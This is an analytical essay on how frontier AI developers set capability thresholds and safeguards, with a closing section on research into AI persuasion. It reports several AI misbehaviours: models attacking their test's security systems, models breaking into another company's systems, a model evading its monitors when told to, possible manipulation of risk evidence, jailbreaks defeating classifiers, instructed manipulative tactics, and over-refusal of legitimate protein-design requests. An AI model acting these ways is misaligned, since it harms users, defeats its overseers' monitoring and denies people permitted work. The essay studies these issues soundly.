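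One reason is that the same ability helps defenders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model finds 100 serious flaws and software makers fix 50 of them before attackers can use them. A stronger model finds 1,000, but the software makers have it too and fix 980 in time, leaving attackers with 20 flaws instead of 50. If the software makers had fixed only 800, attackers would have had 200. The model's score in a hacking test would be the same either way, so the harm that follows from reaching a threshold depends on how quickly other people install repairs.

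Karnofsky's proposal for cyber threats reflects this uncertainty. He suggests that if a model crosses the threshold, the company should study how much it helps attackers and defenders before releasing it widely. The company would therefore have to investigate further before anyone knew which safeguards to apply.

Safeguards against cyber misuse also disrupt more legitimate work than safeguards against biological misuse. Few ordinary users need help with a dangerous virus, but security teams look for flaws in their own software every day. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and some tasks that don't appear directly related to security.

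### AI research: a trigger that may come late

Karnofsky proposed a two-part threshold for automated research much like Anthropic's current one, but he measured acceleration against the pace of 2022 to 2024. He estimated that a top team had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers, and that a model able to replace them could amount to adding hundreds of thousands more.

Anthropic's trigger, a doubling of the rate of progress, has the same weakness as OpenAI's lagging indicator, because a company that waits to observe the speedup already has less time to prepare. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it only expects, but then the trigger depends on a forecast.

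Progress at 2.1 times the normal rate is hardly more dangerous than progress at 1.9 times, so a threshold of two doesn't mark a sharp change in danger. METR's estimate for Anthropic runs from 1.3 to 3, too wide a range to distinguish the two rates. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company suggests that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

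Safeguards for AI research are also hard to design. A company can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but it wants its own researchers to use the model for AI research. OpenAI's framework requires only security controls when a model reaches the High level for self-improvement. Anthropic's plan for its own threshold is much broader, and includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. These measures could help against many dangers, which is useful because nobody knows which danger faster research would bring first.

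### Anthropic acts before it is sure

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the relevant models as a precaution, although it could not establish whether they had crossed its biological threshold. At the time, its policy grouped safeguards into levels named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank.

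Anthropic later called this situation a "zone of ambiguity" because its saturated biology tests could no longer rule out a high risk but could not confirm one either. Precaution can still be reasonable. In the earlier example, a one-in-five chance that a model will cause 500 extra deaths a year amounts to 100 expected deaths a year, twice the tolerance, even though the model has probably not crossed the threshold.

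According to Anthropic, the threshold pushed it to build better safeguards, especially the classifiers that block dangerous content, and it could afford them. But in the month the ASL-3 security standard took effect, Anthropic narrowed it so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that novices were more likely to get unguarded help through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. That argument is sensible, but outsiders may reasonably question how fixed a standard is if the company can revise it so soon.

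The threshold was less useful for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching it would produce evidence it could use to press governments and other companies to act. But the company was unsure whether its own models had crossed the threshold, so its case was weak.

### Why Anthropic replaced its fixed levels

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped listing safeguards for future levels of ability. The company gave three main reasons: the ambiguity of the thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that no company could easily meet alone. To illustrate the last, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest level of security for model weights, is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have made the higher levels easy to comply with, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

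Only the first reason is a criticism of thresholds themselves. The other two would make any expensive promise hard to keep, even if a company could measure the danger well. Karnofsky had predicted in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and had suggested an escape clause for a company whose competitors refused to take part.

Anthropic kept its capability thresholds but changed what should happen when a model reaches one. Its current policy no longer lists controls for future models, an approach Anthropic now considers "overly rigid". It instead recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that particular people, or the models themselves, won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic had already replaced tests chosen in advance with a general argument that a model was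 far enough from the threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin because the science of evaluation wasn't precise enough to support one.

Some if-then commitments remain, but their conditions now include other companies' progress. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make the strong argument. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

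Arguments can take account of evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the policy. But outsiders can check whether a company has installed a listed control much more easily than whether its argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly, and it ultimately wants third parties to judge. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's framework, whose sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance the company needs, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

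### OpenAI reaches a level without safeguards

OpenAI's framework had a different gap, because its promise to halt development at the Critical level came without any safeguards for that level.

OpenAI faced this gap in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

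The confirmation required judgement, because the part of the definition about finding and exploiting flaws refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI reported that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Astra also scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. These results are impressive, but OpenAI had to infer from a few demanding targets what Astra could do to "many" systems.

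It is debatable whether OpenAI halted development as the framework required. The company paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating and had safeguards in place by the time it did. The threshold also does not fully explain the delay, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the breach at Hugging Face and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down.

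By September, OpenAI had worked out that the missing safeguards must prevent malicious users from carrying out serious attacks, and must detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without permission. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged the combined protections sufficient, but gave no refusal rate or other figure that a Critical model must reach.

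The same experience led OpenAI to start rewriting the framework because models were now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI said the growing risks of developing and testing models inside the company meant it needed stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Safeguards at that stage take substantial computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much as running the monitored models.

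OpenAI also can't use a capability threshold to predict how a model will behave. In one test, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never did, although it was the better hacker. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and the access it will have.

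### Do these cases count against thresholds?

Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the threshold in biology, and OpenAI started tightening its controls weeks before it was sure about Astra. Both companies acted when they could no longer show that a model was safely below the threshold. These cases count against the idea that a company can set an exact threshold and act when a test shows that a model has crossed it.

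A looser version of the argument still holds. Under it, a company describes a dangerous ability in advance, prepares the safeguard, and applies it once the tests are no longer reassuring. By its own account, Anthropic did this for biology, because it had already worked out what ASL-3 should contain. OpenAI had not prepared safeguards for Critical cyber ability and had to develop them when the dangerous model already existed. The instruction to halt was better than nothing, but a company with an if-then commitment is supposed to develop the safeguards beforehand.

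Suitability for thresholds helps explain why all three companies test for biological weapons, but it explains little of the attention to cyber or automated research. Companies track those dangers even though they struggle to say where to set the threshold or what should happen when a model crosses it. Anthropic may have had good reason not to set one for cyber.

OpenAI has since proposed a more exact kind of limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of general ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10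 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations.

Perplexity gives a precise number, and OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges the numbers are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity is also much less closely linked to any particular harm than the biological thresholds are. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they would help a novice in a laboratory, so a company would still need separate biology tests.

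## What can a developer do about these dangers?

Another argument for the companies' short lists is tractability, meaning how much a developer can do about a danger. On this view, a company should test first for dangers that its own safeguards can reduce and that nobody else can easily stop later. Whether others can stop a danger can matter more than its size. Suppose one danger would kill 1,000 people and another 200, but outside defences would prevent 90% of the deaths from the first and only 10% from the second, leaving 100 and 180 deaths. A safeguard that prevents half of the remaining deaths would save 50 people from the first danger and 90 from the second.

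OpenAI lists three claims a company can make about malicious users: they can't get the model to help them, monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or they never get access. Safeguards for biology rely mainly on refusals, while those for cyber depend more on limiting who gets access. Automated research is a different problem because the users who matter most work for the company.

### Biology: blocking a narrow set of requests

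A company can block questions about producing dangerous viruses without losing many customers. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this kind of blocking. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in automated tests, 86% of advanced jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model without classifiers and 4.4% against one with them. The accompanying paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers led to refusals in an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The larger drawback was a 23.7% increase in computing power.

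*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs less computing power. A probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the numbers inside Claude as it works, checks every exchange. If an exchange looks suspicious, a larger classifier examines the question and answer together. The probe can be oversensitive because it only triggers a second look. In a trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged one exchange in 2,000 (0.05%). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%.

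Testers spent over 1,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that drew detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions in a set, and didn't find one. This is good evidence that the system would frustrate a novice, although an attacker might not need all eight answers. Experts outside the main testing programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Even a successful jailbreak can leave the attacker with a worse model. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two known attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

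The effect of each improvement is harder to measure. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old design, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against a design that read questions and answers together. The rate roughly halved, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

Most flags can also be wrong even when the flag rate is low. If one exchange in a million came from a would-be attacker, the system would flag about 500 innocent exchanges for every attack it caught. Biologists probably send many of those innocent exchanges. *BioTIER* (2026) describes developers as choosing between refusing broad areas of biology and being more permissive, which lets some dangerous information through.

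*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how much developers differ in what their models refuse. It used 141 protein-design requests in sets of three, with each set describing the same task for a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous organism, and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated pathogen. Across 19 models, the refusal rate ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for others, although a more cautious analysis gave a range of 6 to 78.

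Models that refused more often weren't always better at telling riskier requests from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at this than its predecessors, and no better at catching the risky requests. Grok 4.20 was the best at it, though six other models refused more often. The study is limited because AI models judged the answers and because even the riskiest requests could come from legitimate researchers. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might be useful in a treatment. Still, many biologists could be frustrated even though Anthropic's flag rate across all its users is low.

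None of these figures measures how many attacks the safeguards prevent. The forecasters who expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk also assumed mandatory screening of DNA orders, which AI companies can't impose.

### Cyber: the same request from attackers and defenders

A security engineer and a criminal can send a model the same request to find a flaw in a program and show how to exploit it. The engineer may need a working attack to prove that the flaw is serious and to check that the repair works. A classifier can't reliably tell the two apart from the conversation alone, so a company also has to consider who is asking.

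OpenAI responds by giving users different levels of access. When it announced Astra, it planned to limit advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, then extend access to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. A separate tier, Daybreak Red, covers authorised break-in tests and the development of attacks. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk.

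In November, OpenAI gave some Daybreak Red customers a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. They had also developed working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, and sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they show what defenders could lose if a company blocked all such work.

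Verification doesn't remove that drawback, as OpenAI acknowledged about Astra (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). A large bank can probably prove that its security work is legitimate more easily than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program can. Criminals may also steal or borrow a verified account, so the company still has to monitor its approved customers.

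Monitoring also matters because attackers can try again. At Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in jailbreak tests, ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. The actual chance may differ because real attempts aren't independent and other safeguards operate alongside the model's refusals. Repeated suspicious requests give the company a chance to identify the account and cut it off.

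### AI research: protecting the model and watching its use

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's classifiers or account checks. Companies therefore limit who can access the weights and isolate the computers that hold them. For Astra, OpenAI also encrypted the copies it saved during training.

Weight protection does not prevent misuse or misbehaviour inside the company. After further testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but the models involved were being used in an internal evaluation. By November, the company had extended its controls and was training frontier models without live internet access, using its strongest models to look for ways out of their containment, and monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

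The evidence that this oversight works is mixed. OpenAI reported that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to try. The drop in flags may therefore overstate the improvement, although OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved. The monitoring also has a far higher computing overhead than Anthropic's latest classifiers, at 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) compared with 1%.

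Anthropic recommends that once models can automate AI research, companies restrict even their chief executives' ability to bypass the rules on internal use. It also warns that by then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessments, so reviewers should consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence.

Security can keep a model away from thieves, and monitoring can catch some misbehaviour, but none of these measures slows research. If AI progress is too fast for society to prepare, the direct remedy is to slow down. A company can slow its own research whenever it likes, so in one sense this danger is the most tractable. But slowing down would also hurt the company more than any other remedy if its competitors kept going.

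### When can the rest of society adapt?

Google explains most clearly how outside defences affect its safeguards. For each critical level of ability, it recommends a level of security for the model's weights, based on RAND's scale. "Level 2+" means RAND's second level with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

| Danger | Recommended security | Google's main reasons |
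|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defences against some threats are hard to build, but the people a model would help most are unlikely to be highly capable thieves |
| Cyberattack | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage |
| Manipulation | 2+ | Harm develops more slowly, and social defences are viable |
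| Faster AI research | 3 | Theft could have lasting effects on society's ability to adapt to powerful AI, but the speedup would depend on more than the model alone |
| Fully automated AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far greater abilities, possibly with no effective defence |

Google's security recommendations depend on how strong the likely attackers are as well as how vulnerable society is. It recommends the same level of security for weapons and cyber. Google thinks weapons are difficult to defend against, but that the likely attackers are weak. It thinks cyber attackers may be strong, but that defence is possible.

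In its reasoning about cyber, Google relies on society to adapt after someone steals a model, but it gives no estimate of how quickly that would happen. Software makers can use AI to find and repair flaws, as the Firefox results suggest, but hospitals and small companies may be slow to install the repairs. A state that stole a model quietly might also use it for months before anybody knew they needed to adapt. Google may still be right that stronger security isn't worthwhile.

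If Google is right about outside defences, a developer's ability to reduce the danger is a stronger reason to test for biological weapons and automated research than for cyberattacks or manipulation. A developer's safeguards can reduce cyber risk too, but other people have more chances to stop the harm.

### How long does one company's restraint last?

Open-weight models limit what any of these safeguards can achieve. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, where the developer's classifiers and account checks don't apply. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing, and the developer can't recall the copies. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months, though the gap could be different for a particular ability, such as solving laboratory problems.

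Suppose a new model would cause 100 extra deaths a month without safeguards, and its developer's safeguards prevent 90 of them. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, the safeguards will have saved 360 people. After that they save almost nobody, because attackers switch to the open model. If the open model took a year to appear, the safeguards would save 1,080. The safeguards delay the harm, and the value of that delay depends largely on what other people do with the time.

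Four months could be very useful for cyber defence, because defenders with early access can find and fix many flaws before attackers get a model of similar ability. But it is very little time to develop vaccines or change the law on DNA orders, so a short delay may help least against biological weapons, where outside defences are weakest. Automated research is less exposed to open-weight models, because a thief or a small group would also need enormous computing power. But restraint by one company would matter less if a rival with its own data centres continued.

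This calculation assumes that once models reach a certain level of ability, better ones add no further danger. That may be true of helping novices make a known virus. But a later model might help experts design something worse, and safeguards on each new frontier model would keep its extra abilities from attackers for another few months. If so, a developer can keep reducing the risk even though each model's protection is temporary.

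Attackers may not even have to wait for a model to catch up. Three of the 19 models that Weidener and colleagues tested failed to refuse a separate set of 15 requests that any model should refuse. A model that answers such requests isn't necessarily capable, but the results show that one company's refusals achieve little if an equally good competitor will answer.

### What if a competitor is less careful?

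The frameworks address this problem by considering marginal risk, the risk a company's model adds to that from other companies' models. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own would probably add little risk. It may also accept weaker security for its model when comparable models are less secure.

OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements only if another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm this, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

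Anthropic focuses on disclosure. If it considers industry-wide risk high but justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own marginal contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

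Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can use an equally dangerous one from another company. Anthropic adds that a careful developer that stops may lose its ability to do safety research while the least careful developers set the pace of development.

But the argument fails if every company uses it. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models without safeguards, and an attacker needs only one. Withdrawing any single model would not reduce the risk, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though the five models together create all of the risk.

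OpenAI's conditions don't fully prevent this. If a competitor blocked 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could block 55% and still be more protective. Its condition about overall risk might rule that out, but that condition is easiest to meet when attackers already have plenty of other models to choose from. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small, which makes the shared problem visible but doesn't solve it.

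Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' protection, and to delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI's proposal for shared standards had a similar aim, since the company doesn't want cautious developers to suffer commercially, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Both approaches depend on other companies cooperating, which no developer can guarantee through its own safeguards.

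### Do the lists suit the companies?

A less charitable explanation for the lists is that they suit the companies' business. In the usual biological or cyber scenario, an outsider misuses the model and the company responds with a filter. It can flag one exchange in 2,000 and keep selling to everyone else. But to reduce harms to ordinary customers who use the product as intended, it might have to make the product less appealing or sell less of it. OpenAI, for example, says that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions.

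The companies' own documents give this criticism some support. Google cites "costs to innovation" as a reason against stronger security for both cyber and manipulation. Cunningham and colleagues say that the computing cost and refusal rate of Anthropic's first classifiers made them less practical to deploy. A company has to consider such drawbacks, since it is unlikely to keep a safeguard if they are too great, but its idea of a tractable danger then depends partly on what it is willing to give up.

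The best reply is that the companies have given up a good deal because of some of the listed dangers. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release, and OpenAI restricted work that legitimate customers wanted Astra to do. OpenAI has also paused internal training and held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company that wanted to blame only outsiders would also be unlikely to list automated research, which it does itself.

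OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence than they appear, because they came after its models had broken into another company's systems. Fear of another incident, or of regulation, may explain the pauses as well as the framework does. The reply also barely addresses how strong the safeguards are. At the High level, OpenAI requires protection against misuse for biology before release, but only security controls for AI self-improvement. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for known biological weapons, but for automated research it says it cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be. Part of the difference is technical, since keeping out a foreign state is harder than stopping a novice. But the companies' promises are also weakest for the work they have the most commercial reason to continue. Self-interest explains those weak promises better than it explains which dangers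 the companies chose to list.

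## Why did OpenAI drop persuasion while Google DeepMind added manipulation?

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its framework. Both companies had access to the same research, so their disagreement is a good test of whether the arguments about severity, measurement, thresholds and tractability are enough to determine which dangers a company should track.

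The companies also used different terms. Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, such as a doctor showing a patient good evidence. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, in which the persuader gets around a person's ability to reason, as a salesman does by inventing a deadline.

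### What the companies decided

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), when the company dropped the category, it said it would stop assessing models for this risk before release. OpenAI would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use its models.

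OpenAI dropped persuasion for two main reasons. It said persuasion didn't fit its criteria, particularly its definition of severe harm, and it thought many of the problems needed society-wide remedies, such as laws on content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from). OpenAI put nuclear weapons and self-replication on its research list, but not persuasion.

Anthropic left persuasion out for a different reason. In a footnote to its May 2025 policy, it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. Anthropic had published measurements of its models' persuasiveness a year earlier, so it presumably meant that it didn't understand the danger well enough, not that the ability couldn't be measured.

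Google responded to similar uncertainty by adding a threshold and calling it exploratory. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a model that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) summarised the new category as covering models so persuasive that they can change users' beliefs. Models could already change users' beliefs, so Google's threshold is demanding because it requires severe harm. The definition gives no figure for how persuasive a model would have to be. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the April 2026 version, notes that Google groups manipulation with weapons and cyber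 as a misuse risk, so the concern is a person using the model to manipulate others.

OpenAI brought manipulation back into its documents in May 2026, in the governance framework it wrote to meet its legal duties. It describes the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. The framework has three tiers of ability each for cyber, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, as Google does, but concludes that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing models beforehand.

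### Can AI out-persuade people?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people's answers by an average of 11.8 points compared with a control group. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

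Facts worked better than psychological techniques. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told just to be as persuasive as possible, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But when that GPT-4o version was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

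An influence campaign might not need a frontier model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Many of the same researchers compared AI with skilled people in a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policy. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

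| Human persuaders | Preparation | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, with about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
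| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, using a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came largely from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

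This result makes it harder to separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Giving someone 37 mostly true claims in a quarter of an hour appeals to their reason, but may also leave them no time to examine any of the claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI about 21p more.

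AI's effect on what people do can't be reliably inferred from its effect on their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI raised the share who signed real petitions by as much as 19.7 percentage points. But there was no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. A company that tested only for changed opinions could therefore misjudge how well its model gets people to act.

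The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people from the three opinion experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months, when people received a new bonus that they could keep or donate.

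### What Google tested

Google's researchers looked for manipulative behaviour as well as its effects. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. One group read cards that favoured one option. A second group talked to a model with a hidden goal of promoting an option, and a third talked to a model that was also instructed to use manipulative tactics such as false urgency or appeals to fear.

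The model did best in finance, where both versions changed more people's minds than the cards did and got more of them to stake part of a bonus on their chosen investments. On public policy, both versions changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no significant effect on donations. This is consistent with the Save the Children result, because Gemini was arguing about a policy and wasn't asking for money. The model did worst in health, where, without instructions to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening a view that people already held.

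In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. But the model often changed people's minds about equally well with or without the instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, although Akbulut and colleagues present these correlations as exploratory.

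These results create a practical problem for testing. A company can cheaply have another AI model count the manipulative tactics in a transcript, but the count is little help in judging whether the manipulation works. To find that out, the company has to recruit people, probably separately for each subject and country, because results in one didn't reliably carry over to another. King (2026), one of the Google executives who announced the threshold, also warns in an account of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in these studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

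### From a changed opinion to mass harm

None of these experiments measured a severe harm, and Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing participants real harm would be unethical. As with biology, someone has to infer the risk of severe harm from the experimental results.

A close election shows how much the missing steps matter. Suppose 30 million people vote and the winner leads by 150,000. The loser needs 75,000 people to switch sides to close the gap, because each switch narrows it by two votes. Suppose also that a conversation changes the chance of switching by as many percentage points as it moved opinions in the 2026 study. This assumption is generous, since people may hold their choice of party more firmly than their view of one policy.

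| When the conversation takes place | Change in the chance of switching | Conversations needed | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the vote | 12.9 points | About 580,000 | 2% |
| Five to ten months earlier | 1.9 points | About 3.9 million | 13% |

The fading of the effect therefore matters much less if a campaign can reach people in the last few days. Getting them to talk to a chatbot is probably harder. The participants in these studies were paid, and the median conversation in the 2026 opinion experiments lasted 14 minutes. Few voters may spend that long with a political chatbot that contacts them unasked. Opposing campaigns can also use AI, which would cancel some of the effect.

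Even if the campaign changed the election result, that would not in itself amount to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To meet OpenAI's threshold, the new government would have to do something disastrous that its rival would not have done. Nobody disputes that a pandemic is harmful, but people would disagree bitterly about whether a government had done such a thing, and an AI company would be badly placed to judge.

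Fraud could meet the threshold more directly because its losses are in money. If AI-assisted scams cost each victim $1,000, it would take 200 million victims to reach $200 billion, but the losses could build up over years and across many countries. As with cyberattacks, many moderate frauds could presumably count together as severe harm.

A field trial could close part of this gap. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, some political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A campaign could randomly assign voters to receive messages from AI, from a volunteer or from nobody, then record how many reply and compare turnout and voting intentions. Hackenburg and colleagues also want to know whether repeated conversations sustain an effect, and how often AI replaces persuasion that people would have encountered anyway. Police and banks could compare losses from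 scams that used AI with losses from those that didn't.

A field trial could show that AI persuasion is too weak outside a paid study to matter much, or that AI can swing elections. The second result would be alarming, but it would not establish how much damage swinging an election does.

### Was OpenAI right to rely on monitoring?

Several experts criticised the removal when interviewed by Goldman and Kahn. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian countries. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems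 came close to posing it.

Later experiments support Etzioni on how persuasive models are, but OpenAI's argument was about the severity of the harm, and it hadn't denied that models could persuade people. Radsch's examples are serious harms to individuals, which OpenAI's definition excludes unless the total harm is enormous. Her criticism is therefore a stronger objection to the definition than to how OpenAI applied it.

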